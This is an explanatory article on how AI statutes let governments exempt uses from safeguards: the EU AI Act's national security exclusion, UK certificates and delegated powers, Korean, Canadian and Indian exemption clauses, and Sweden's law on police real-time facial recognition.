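# Executive carve-out powers in AI statutes: how they are drafted, used and limited

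## What executive carve-outs are and how they are made

An executive carve-out is a provision in a law that lets a government, or one of its agencies, decide when the law's protections stop applying. Suppose a police force wants cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a list of wanted people. The law requires the force to test the system, have an officer check every match and tell the public where the cameras are. If the same law allows a minister to lift those duties for policing, the force can ask the minister to do so instead of complying.

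Safeguards are legal duties that limit how a public body or company uses AI, such as testing, human review, notice to the person affected or prior authorisation. A carve-out is any provision that exempts a use, a body or a whole field from some or all of these duties. Legislatures write many carve-outs and fix their limits in the text. A carve-out is executive when the government or an agency decides how far it reaches. Such provisions appear in new AI statutes and in older data protection law, which governs much police AI because the systems use personal data.

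The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known set of AI safeguards. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product safety law, with stricter rules for riskier systems. The Act bans a list of practices, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places (identifying people at a distance as they pass). Many of these bans have exceptions. High-risk systems, such as tools for hiring staff or predicting offences, are legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and provide for human oversight, and a public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. Systems below that level have light duties (a chatbot's provider must make sure people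 know they are dealing with a machine) or none. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own rules. A carve-out from a ban therefore makes a forbidden practice legal, while one from the high-risk rules lets an already legal system run without the required checks.

### The forms

Drafters can vary a carve-out by who decides on the exemption, whom it covers, how long it lasts, and who can object.

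An exclusion limits the law's scope, so the law never applies to the excluded field. The AI Act has one for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An exemption is narrower because it releases a body or use only from named duties, while the rest of the law still applies. For instance, UK data protection law exempts personal data from a list of its provisions where national security requires it.

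A derogation is a temporary or conditional permission to depart from a rule, usually for an emergency or a listed purpose. Under the AI Act, a national authority may, for exceptional reasons of public security, allow the use of a high-risk system for a limited period while it is still undergoing its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A waiver is narrower, and is an official's decision to release one system or use from a duty. In a US federal agency, the chief AI officer can waive required practices for a single "high-impact" system, the American counterpart of "high-risk".

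Two devices are specific to the UK. A national security certificate is a minister's signed statement that an exemption is needed for national security, and everyone must treat it as conclusive unless a tribunal quashes it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has published a 2024 certificate for the Security Service (MI5), titled *Section 27 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State*. A designation notice, also signed by a minister, applies the rules for intelligence services to data processing that they carry out jointly with the police.

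Last, a power to amend lets a minister rewrite the safeguard itself. A UK data protection bill that reached the House of Lords in December 2023 would have let a minister "vary" the safeguards on automated decisions, including decisions by the police.

| Form | Who decides | For whom | For how long | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The legislature, unless it leaves the boundary to a decree | A whole field | Until the law changes | Someone who argues in court that a use lies outside the field |
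| Exemption | The legislature sets the terms; the body relying on them often judges whether it meets them | A body or purpose, for named duties | While the purpose lasts | A regulator or court |
| Derogation | A public authority | A system or situation | A set period, or while a condition holds | Whoever the law names; under the AI Act, the European Commission and other member states |
| Waiver | An official | One system or use | Until it expires or the official withdraws it | Usually only superiors in government |
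| Certificate | A minister | The data it describes | As the certificate provides; the statute sets no limit | A person directly affected, before a tribunal |
| Power to amend | A minister | Anyone the new rules name | Until someone changes the rules again | Parliament, by a vote; a court, if the rules exceed the power |

### How ministers make law

Certificates, waivers and notices are single decisions that a minister or official can usually make without involving the legislature. A power to amend instead works through delegated legislation, which consists of rules that a minister or agency makes under a power granted in an Act. Most of the UK's general public law takes this form, according to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament.

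The process starts with the enabling power, a clause in what lawyers call the parent Act. It might read: "The Secretary of State may by regulations exempt a police force from any duty in this Part." The clause sets out who may make the rules, what the rules may cover and how Parliament can respond to them. The minister's department then drafts regulations under the clause, perhaps years later, normally as a statutory instrument, and lays them before Parliament. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of the standard handbook on parliamentary procedure, explains that the level of control at this stage depends in each case on the parent Act.

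About two-thirds of instruments follow the usual version of the negative procedure. The minister signs the regulations, which makes them law, and they stand unless one of the two Houses votes against them within 40 days. Nothing guarantees that the House of Commons will hold a debate or a vote in that time. By convention the regulations reach Parliament at least 21 days before they take effect. (In a rarer version the minister lays a draft and waits out the 40 days before signing.)

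Under the affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft and cannot sign it until the Commons, and usually the Lords, has debated and approved it. The Hansard Society says this normally takes four to six weeks and that 20 to 25 per cent of instruments follow this procedure. Under the "made affirmative" version, for urgent cases, the minister signs first and the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. A police force could therefore be using its newly exempted cameras on the day the minister signs, before Parliament has voted.

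Under either procedure, Parliament can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it. If the minister puts facial recognition for finding missing children and for catching shoplifters in one instrument, a member who accepts only the first use has to vote for both or neither. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied* (2021) calls this choice "all or nothing". A few Acts require an enhanced procedure, in which Parliament sees a proposal and can suggest changes before the minister lays the final version.

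A Henry VIII power is a power to amend an Act of Parliament by delegated legislation. It attracts special suspicion because a bill passes through several stages in each House, with line-by-line amendment, whereas regulations that undo part of the resulting Act get at most one debate in each House. For AI safeguards, this means that even a narrow power to amend the Act can weaken a duty that Parliament wrote into it. Still, whether something is a Henry VIII power is a poor test of how dangerous it is. As the Hansard Society points out, ministers need one even to update the name of an agency in an Act. An ordinary power can also have large effects. If an Act protects people from automated decisions "except for policing purposes as defined in regulations", the minister can widen the exception a long way without amending the Act.

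Three parliamentary committees oversee this system. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee reads bills and reports when one gives ministers too much power or subjects the power to too little scrutiny. When a minister uses a power to make regulations, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines their policy. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks that they are legal and stay within what the Act allows, according to UK Parliament's *Secondary legislation*. The committees can question the government, criticise and recommend, but they cannot amend or block anything, and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee concedes that the procedures "lack teeth". Courts have a narrower role but a stronger remedy, because they can strike down regulations that go beyond the enabling power. They cannot strike down an Act.

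The EU counterpart is the delegated act. An EU law can authorise the European Commission, the Union's executive, to supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of that law. Under the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months. The process resembles the British negative procedure, and objecting is difficult because it requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Either institution can also revoke the power. The Commission can use delegated acts to add or remove entries on the list of high-risk systems, but only a full new law can change the list of prohibited practices.

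South Korea's AI law leaves many details to a presidential decree, which the National Assembly does not vote on. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* dates the signature to 21 January 2026. The Act and the decree both took effect the next day, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, so companies and agencies had the final text for one day before it bound them. The Act does not apply to AI developed and used only for national defence or security. A presidential decree also designates which systems those are, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, so the executive decides in practice what the legislature's exclusion covers.

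### National security, public security and law enforcement

Many carve-outs depend on the distinctions between law enforcement, public security and national security. Law enforcement means preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, and carrying out sentences. Public security means protecting people and essential services from serious danger, such as violent disorder or sabotage of a power station; the AI Act counts police work against such threats as part of law enforcement. National security concerns the survival and basic functioning of the state. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on the retention of telephone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice described it as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, for example against terrorism. The court ranked national security above fighting even serious crime, so it can justify deeper intrusions.

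The term used to define a carve-out determines which safeguards still apply. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) quotes the AI Act's explanatory recital, under which a system built for national security comes back under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for law enforcement or public security. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, whatever type of body is involved. A face-matching program can therefore be exempt when an agency uses it solely to track foreign spies, but covered when a police force uses it to look for burglars. South Korea's law makes a similar division. It lists the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests as high-impact AI (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025), while AI used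 only for security can fall outside the law altogether.

Policing and national security are hard to separate in terrorism and related cases, where the same work may be both a police investigation and a national security operation. Constantino and van der Linden object that "national security" has no uniform meaning and that governments stretch it to cover secret services, military intelligence and even police intelligence units. If a clause uses the term without defining it, the agency that wants the exemption is the first to interpret it.

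### Why legislators grant them, and what worries critics

Governments defend carve-outs on two general grounds. One is that legislators cannot foresee what operations will require. Parliamentary time is short, technology changes, and a duty that fits today's system may be pointless or harmful for its successor. The British government defended several powers in the 2023 data protection bill in this way, saying that unexpected difficulties might arise and ministers would have to act swiftly. The Lords committee's *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) replied that almost any new law can have unforeseen consequences, so the argument would justify such a power in every bill. It added that the powers were not confined to corrections and that ministers could have used them to change policy. *Democracy Denied* had already disputed the premise that Parliament is too slow, citing how fast it legislated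 for Brexit and the pandemic. The government's argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects, because AI systems do change faster than statutes, but it supports a power to update safeguards better than a power to remove them.

The other ground for a carve-out is secrecy. If an intelligence service must publish which software it uses and where that software fails, the people it is watching will read this too. Even confidential disclosure to a regulator is risky, since every additional reader is a possible leak, and foreign partners may share a tool only on condition that nobody else sees it. These are good reasons to restrict publication, but weaker reasons to waive testing or human review, which an agency can carry out in secret. The AI Act still requires high-risk police systems to be registered, but in a section of the register closed to the public.

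Critics worry, first, that the exception will outgrow the rule. The UK police certificate, for example, has expanded. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* as first passed, a minister could certify only that particular restrictions, mostly on what the police had to tell people about their data, were "necessary and proportionate" to protect national security. Parliament has since amended the Act so that a certificate can cover exemption from any or all of a longer list of provisions, and the minister certifies that the exemption is "required", with no mention of proportionality. Parliament made this change openly, by statute, but critics can expect less openness when the minister holds the power to widen an exception.

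The second worry is that nobody outside government can see how a carve-out is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey partly for this reason. Carve-outs for those fields recurred across the sample, but the rules that replace the ordinary law are often unpublished, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether they are secret or do not exist. Privacy International, a campaign group, made a similar complaint about certificates while Parliament was debating the 2018 Act. It called the regime "opaque and undemocratic" and found little sign of any set procedure for issuing them. The regulator publishes certificates, which answers part of that complaint. The MI5 certificate, for example, shows that the exemption exists and which provisions it may displace. But the law lets a minister describe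 the data in general terms, so a published certificate need not reveal which AI systems process that data.

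## Deciding whether to place national security outside the law

A drafter has to decide early whether the safeguards will apply to national security work at all. Excluding it is the bluntest option. Where an exclusion applies, the regulator has no case to open and the courts have no duties to enforce, so a poorly defined exclusion does more damage than a careless exemption from one or two duties. The EU's exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The Act's first big revision, the "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026, left the wording unchanged, as the amended text in *Article 2 Scope* shows.

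### The words of Article 2(3)

The paragraph begins with a general statement that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. Its operative part then excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it are separate events under the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain that placing on the market means first supplying a system in the EU, including through online access. Putting into service means supplying it for first use or building it for one's own use, and "use" covers the rest of the system's lifecycle. The Act can therefore apply to a company's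 sale of a system but not to a particular customer's use of it.

The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion narrow. A company that offers a face-matching system for both counter-espionage and policing has not marketed it exclusively for national security, so it has to comply with the Act. A harder case is a joint counter-terrorism unit that runs one search partly to map a network and partly to gather evidence for a trial. Read literally, the Act applies, because that use is not exclusively for national security. But in the text published by the Council of the EU, the opening sentence of recital 24, which explains the article, omits "exclusively". A government could therefore argue that the intelligence part of the search stays outside the Act. However, a recital cannot override an article, and the Commission treats this one as a guide to what "exclusively" means. The Commission's guidelines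 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

The phrase "with or without modification" deals with software that a spy agency buys from outside. It means the Act does not govern the agency's use of a product, whether the agency runs it unchanged or removes half its functions. Without the phrase, someone could argue that a product built for the police stays under the Act when a spy agency uses it, until the agency has turned it into something different.

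The most disputed phrase in the EU AI Act's national security exclusion is "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", which allows the exclusion to cover private firms. In the Commission's example, the Act does not apply to a private operator that runs real-time facial recognition to gather intelligence at an intelligence agency's request. The phrase also means that an intelligence service doing police work comes under the Act. EU security bodies such as Europol and Frontex, the border agency, stay under the Act. Earlier rulings by the EU's court on telecoms companies make it doubtful that member states can exempt private firms so completely.

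A further sentence extends the exclusion to systems that nobody has supplied in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for security or defence. If a contractor abroad processes images and sends back a list of names, for instance, the exclusion holds only if the names are used for nothing else. The paragraph exempts only "AI systems", whereas the Act's exclusion for scientific research exempts "AI systems or AI models". On this wording, a company that releases a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties for the model even if an intelligence service builds on it. Governments could cite the general statement about member states' powers to dispute this. Still, the omission of models could matter a good deal, since a service that builds on a commercial model inherits whatever testing the developer had to do.

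### One system passing between agencies

Recital 24 contains most of what is needed to follow a single product from police to spies and back.

| What happens | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a face-matching system to a police force, which uses it to find suspects | Yes, to the sale and to the use | The company and the force |
| An intelligence service acquires the same product to follow suspected foreign agents | Not to the service's use; the product itself stays covered | The company |
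| The service retrains its copy on its own images | No | Nobody, for the retrained copy |
| The service lends the retrained copy to the police for a murder inquiry | Yes, even if the loan lasts a week | The force |

The answer at the first step is "yes", but not all the rules apply yet. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk police systems have not started. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives their new deadline as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, the exclusion mainly determines who is exempt from the bans.

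The scheme is hardest to apply at the last step, when the police borrow the system. The recital requires anyone who uses a security system for another purpose to make it comply with the Act, unless it already does, and the Commission adds that the user must verify this beforehand. But the intelligence service has retrained the system since the company checked it. Normally, a person who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. Here the service made the modification while outside the Act, so the duty to ensure compliance falls on a police force that did not do the retraining and may not know which images were used or how often the system now picks the wrong face. The service can refuse to tell them. A careful force would retest the system from scratch or decline the loan, but a less careful one would rely on the original paperwork.

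The law is less clear if the service keeps the system and hands over only a name. If it ran the search because detectives asked for help with a burglary, that is law enforcement use and the Act applies to the service. If it ran the search for its own reasons and the name later turned out to interest the police, the recital does not clearly bring the search back under the Act, because it deals with new uses of a *system*. A drafter could close this gap by making the exclusion depend on how people use the output, as Article 2(3) already does for foreign systems.

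The scheme has a less obvious benefit. A product sold to both markets must meet the Act's standards, so the intelligence service also gets the safeguards built into it (accuracy testing, logging, documentation). The service still escapes the duties on users, such as having trained staff oversee the system. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, argues that a supplier who wanted to avoid the Act would have to build a separate version for security customers alone, which might not be profitable. That seems plausible for off-the-shelf tools, but less so for the largest services, which can pay for bespoke systems. Nothing stops a service from disabling the logs once it has the product, either.

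### How governments won the clause

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states later widened the exclusion. The Verfassungsblog article traces their wording to an almost identical clause in their 2021 position on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications. In 2020, the EU's court had ruled that EU law still applied when states made private companies retain data for security reasons. Governments wanted an exclusion that covered private companies too, and they already had this wording when they negotiated the AI Act.

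The best account of those negotiations is Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann's (2025) article for the journalism consortium Investigate Europe, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. They analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to people who attended. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden later backed the French position. A source in the European Parliament called the exclusion one of the toughest battles of the negotiation, "and we lost it".

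France's lead role looks well established. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reports that France again led a group trying to change parts of the agreed text just before the ambassadors' vote of 2 February 2024. But the word "maintained" suggests that the exclusion was already in the governments' own draft by November 2022 and that France was defending it. Eight other governments supported the clause, so it was closer to a common position of interior ministries than to a French manoeuvre.

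Maggiore and colleagues overstate what the clause permits. They write that police could now freely aim AI surveillance at climate demonstrations if they have national security concerns, and that no restrictions on surveillance in public spaces remain where a state thinks national security requires it. But under the Commission's guidelines, published two weeks later, the Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent or investigate crime, or to guard against threats to public security. The guidelines also adopt the court's definition of national security, under which the activity must be capable of seriously destabilising a country's fundamental structures, and few protests come near that threshold.

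A weaker form of the worry remains, because the ministry or police force classifies its use of AI before anyone else reviews that classification. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer interviewed for the investigation, expected the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that oversight mostly begins after the violation and that the people affected are often unable to complain.

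There is little evidence so far of governments using Article 2(3) to avoid regulation. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) looked for cases in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, written for a campaign group that wants the exclusion narrowed, but two of their most prominent examples do not involve the exclusion. France justified the AI cameras at the 2024 Olympics on public security grounds, and Hungary, which used facial recognition against participants in banned Pride events, had not invoked national security when they wrote.

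Governments have already cited national security to keep welfare algorithms secret. In 2018, Spain's government refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and gave national security as a reason. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025. Serbia's government gave the same reason for withholding a welfare algorithm from the country's equality commissioner. Neither government was relying on the AI Act, which does not bind Serbia and came after both systems. But a government that uses national security to justify secrecy about an electricity subsidy can be expected to try the same argument for a camera network. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written a year after the Act's bans took effect, found no announced enforcement action on prohibited practices, so no regulator has yet had to answer the argument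 in public.

### The Council of Europe's softer version

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty entirely.

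The Convention's exemption is broader in scope than Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. "Related to" covers far more than "exclusively for", and the interests in question are the state's own, so a police database that also serves the intelligence service would probably qualify. But the Convention only permits states to exclude security, and does so on the understanding that the excluded activities will be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and will respect democratic institutions. Article 2(3) has no such condition.

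For European states, the condition repeats obligations they already have. The Verfassungsblog article points out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security, and that the official commentary on the AI treaty lists the Convention among the obligations that continue to apply. For a signatory from outside Europe, such as the United States or Japan, "applicable" law means fewer treaties, without the Strasbourg court to enforce them. The condition is probably most useful in argument, because a government cannot easily present the exclusion as unrestricted permission when the same sentence refers to human rights law.

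### When the government draws the line itself

The EU and the Council of Europe have fixed the wording of their national security exclusions, so a government can widen them only by stretching what the words mean. Some legislatures have instead let the executive write all or part of the exclusion.

South Korea places national security partly outside its AI Basic Act. The Act limits the exemption to defence or security only, and the presidential decree has to stay within that limit. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specifies the scope of defence and security *tasks* in Article 2, so the exemption depends on the task and does not cover everything a listed agency does. The public learned little else from the ministry's announcement, which covered the exemption in two sentences and a note that the EU has a similar one.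 It named no agency or task, but gave a full table to the contents of an impact assessment.

The ministry took comments from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry announced two days after the deadline that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The comments had focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact systems, which is unsurprising because companies write most submissions and don't object to an exemption.

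The government revised the decree within months. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's notice on the draft revision, lists the main changes, which cover who counts as vulnerable in relation to AI, which products get priority in public purchasing, who can receive subsidies, and rules for start-up funding and research institutes. None of them concerns the defence and security exemption, nor does anything in the final version as described in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The ministry published the draft on 21 May, the government approved it on 14 July, and it was due to take effect on 21 July. The government could add a new exempt task by the same route in two months, without a vote in the National Assembly. It could also use the decree to extend protections, since the Act lets the decree add new areas of high-impact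 AI, as the CSET translation shows.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have gone further. It would have covered the private sector and excluded federal institutions. Section 3(2) also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, or anyone else responsible for a federal or provincial department whom the cabinet named by regulation. The bill set no criteria for adding names. The cabinet did not have to find that a department did security work, so it could have named the minister responsible for pensions. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the power was never used.

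The Canadian clause also shows the problem with basing an exclusion on the government body involved rather than the system's purpose. If a contractor, under the defence minister's direction, supplied an AI tool for screening applicants for accounting jobs at the ministry, the Canadian law would not have applied to the tool, even though it had nothing to do with national security. The EU's clause would not exclude the same tool, because its purpose is recruitment.

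India's exemption power is in a data protection statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023. Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt any "instrumentality of the State" from the whole Act by notification, in the interests of one of several listed aims. These include the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states and public order, which covers much of everyday policing. When an exempt body passes personal data to the central government, the government's processing of that data is also exempt. By contrast, Recital 24 of the EU AI Act brings a system back under the law once someone uses it for ordinary purposes.

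An earlier Indian bill, from 2019, would have required the government to record its reasons in writing and the exempt agency to follow prescribed safeguards and an oversight mechanism. Parliament passed the 2023 Act without either requirement. The Act also omits exemption notifications from the list of those that the government must lay before Parliament.

The government has been slow to use the power. The rules it issued under the Act in November 2025 named no exempt bodies and scheduled section 17 to take effect only in May 2027. India's older Right to Information Act 2005 gives some idea of how the government may use the power. That Act has a schedule of exempt intelligence and security organisations, which the government can extend by notification. It added the Central Bureau of Investigation, best known for corruption cases, in 2011 and the national computer emergency response team in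 2023. The 2005 Act still allows requests for information about alleged corruption and human rights violations, even when they concern an exempt body, but section 17(2) has no equivalent provision.

If a legislature lets the executive decide what falls outside the law, the Korean model is the safest of these, because a court or a committee can check each listed task against the word "only" in the statute. The Canadian clause would have given them no standard for checking a name.

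### The argument for exclusion

Recital 24 gives three reasons for leaving national security out: it is the member states' responsibility, the work differs in nature from other work and has its own operational needs, and other national rules already apply to it.

The treaty argument has the strongest legal basis but is the hardest to use outside the EU. It holds that the EU had no authority to regulate national security because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. Critics answer that the treaty does not give governments a blanket exemption. The Commission's guidelines quote the EU's court as saying that EU law does not cease to apply just because a measure is taken to protect national security. If the treaty alone justified the exclusion, Article 2(3) of the AI Act would need only its opening statement and would not have to cover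 private suppliers. Governments can reply that a clear boundary avoids years of litigation over what the treaty means. That is a fair point about drafting, but it doesn't create a power to exempt activities that the treaty leaves under EU law.

Unlike the EU, the Korean, Canadian and Indian parliaments have full authority over their own security services. If they leave those services out of an AI law, they do so by choice and must justify it on grounds other than a lack of authority.

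The case for excluding national security from an AI statute usually rests on operational need. Security services worry about leaks and may need to deploy a system within days. The worry about leaks is sharper under EU law, where a product safety regulator belongs to a network with authorities from 26 other countries. But an agency can still test in secret. In October 2024 the United States adopted a framework for AI in national security that required agencies to assess risks and test performance before using high-impact systems, with the results kept inside government. Defenders of exclusion could reply that this proves their point, since the United States wrote rules for security agencies instead of applying a consumer safety law to them. That reply is reasonable, but it is an argument for separate rules, and a legislature that relies on it ought to make sure they exist.

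The argument then depends on its last premise, that the services already answer to someone. Many answer to judges who approve warrants, parliamentary committees or specialist tribunals. Data protection law can also apply to some of their work, at least where the data came from private companies, according to the Verfassungsblog article. But Article 2(3) applies whether or not these checks exist. A member state with almost no intelligence oversight gets the same exclusion as one with strong oversight, and a state that abolished its oversight body would still get it.

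Existing oversight also tends to cover different issues from AI safeguards. A judge who approves a warrant considers whether the service may watch a particular person, while AI safeguards address whether the tool works, how often it flags the wrong person and whether an officer would notice. This difference hardly mattered for telephone taps, but it matters more when a system sifts millions of records and proposes whom to watch, because the error then comes before the warrant and shapes the evidence that the judge sees. Defenders of an exemption can say that oversight bodies will learn to examine software, and some may, but until they do, the most capable systems will get the least testing.

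A legislature could make the exclusion conditional on the premise that other law already governs the security services. The exclusion would apply only while another law requires the service to test its systems, keep records and answer to an independent body with clearance to inspect them. Where no such law exists, the ordinary safeguards would stay in force, with publication restricted. Services would dislike this because someone would have to judge whether the other law is good enough, and in the EU, member states would resist letting the Commission or the court make that judgment. A national parliament doesn't face this difficulty because it can pass the security rules first and have the exclusion start on the day they take effect.

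## Setting conditions for police use of prohibited AI

The AI Act applies to ordinary policing, so a government that wants its officers to use a banned technique has to meet conditions. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Paragraphs 2 to 7 set out how a member state can lift that ban for individual searches.

The ban applies only to systems that meet all four elements listed by Future of Privacy Forum: remote identification, in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. The high-risk rules apply instead to a shop that scans customers for known thieves on its own account, and to detectives who run last month's recordings through the same software. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay, because "real-time" covers brief lags as well as instant matching.

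### From the ban to a lawful search

Suppose detectives believe that a murder suspect is hiding near a city's main station, and they want the cameras there to look for his face. The law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the conditions they have to meet. They need one of three permitted purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
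- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence, for an offence listed in Annex II of the Act that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The list includes murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and a dozen other offences. The search must also be "strictly necessary" for the purpose.

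Police can use the exception in Article 5 only if their country has passed a law that allows it. That law must specify the purposes and offences it covers and set rules for requesting, granting and supervising authorisations. The government must send the law to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting it. The law can be stricter than Article 5 but not looser.

Before using the system, the police force must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including whom the cameras will scan and how this could harm them. It must also register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, the force can start using the system before registering it, but only after completing the assessment.

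The force then needs authorisation for each use from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That authority must find, on "objective evidence or clear indications", that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that it covers only the period, area and people necessary. It must also weigh the harm that might follow without the search against the consequences for everyone concerned, including passers-by.

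If a suspect is about to board a train, detectives can start using the system at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. The Commission's guidelines allow this only where getting authorisation first was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, the force must stop using the system immediately and delete the data and all the results.

A match alone cannot justify an arrest. The guidelines call for two trained people to confirm the match separately, although Article 14(5) of the Act allows national law to drop the double check for police where it would be disproportionate.

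After using the system, the force must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on the combined figures. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any.

Article 5(2) allows a search "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Read literally, this would rule out looking for a kidnapped child whose identity is already known. The Swedish government reads it as limiting each search to particular people, whom police may locate as well as identify. That must be right, since the third purpose expressly mentions locating a suspect. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), by the legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah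 Tas, raises the harder problem that there may be no specific individual to target when police know an attack is coming but not who will carry it out. The Commission's guidelines relax the single-target rule for terrorist threats, so this is the purpose under which a search can most easily become a scan of everyone.

### Sweden takes up the option

Sweden adopted its law in response to gang violence. Gang shootings killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 over three years (Biometric Update, *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*). The government asked Kazimir Åberg, a legislative expert, to prepare a proposal, and he finished in six months (Inside Telecom, *Svensk politi bør få bruke automatisk ansiktsgjenkjenning, foreslår ekspert*). The justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, announced the proposal in March 2025 and said that police "must have access to effective tools" to push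 back gang crime (The Star, *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition*, 2025).

Courts, regulators and campaign groups then told the government that Åberg's draft was looser than the AI Act, because it allowed searches "of particular importance" and accepted fairly weak suspicion. The government's revised bill, *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), instead required absolute necessity and reasonable suspicion. It also limited preventive use to imminent and serious offences. The consultation delayed the start by about six months from the original plan of early 2026.

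Parliament approved the bill in May 2026 and the law took effect on 1 July. The report by parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet), *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, records dissents from three parties. The Centre Party wanted to reject the bill. It said the Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, had found that the bill went considerably further than was needed to fight gang shootings and bombings. The Left and the Greens wanted stronger safeguards and a time limit of about five years. The Social Democrats, also in opposition, did not dissent.

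In Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, parliament's notice of the vote, there are four grounds for a search. Police may look for:

- a suspected victim of kidnapping, trafficking or exploitation, or a missing person who may be the victim of a crime;
- someone who poses an imminent risk of committing a serious crime that endangers another person's life or physical safety;
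- someone under reasonable suspicion of a serious crime with a sentencing range that includes four years in prison or more;
- someone with a conviction for such a crime who has yet to serve the sentence.

The statute, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), splits the first ground in two and limits exploitation to sexual services. It is narrower than the AI Act on missing people, because it does not let police use real-time facial recognition to look for a patient who has wandered out of a hospital unless they suspect a crime.

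The third ground is less precise because it refers to Annex II without listing the corresponding Swedish offences. The Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) objected in *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) that people deciding in a hurry will need a list, and that agencies will have to write one if parliament does not. The government replied, correctly, that some offences qualify only in certain circumstances, such as burglary if it is organised and robbery if the robber is armed. But Article 5(5) requires national law to specify the offences, and the Swedish reference to Annex II leaves part of that task to whoever signs the permit.

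Each permit must specify the person, the purpose, the period, the area and the reasons, and it lasts a month at most. The area may be no larger than absolutely necessary, but the law sets no outer limit. The Prosecution Authority welcomed the inquiry's remark that a permit might sometimes have to cover the whole country.

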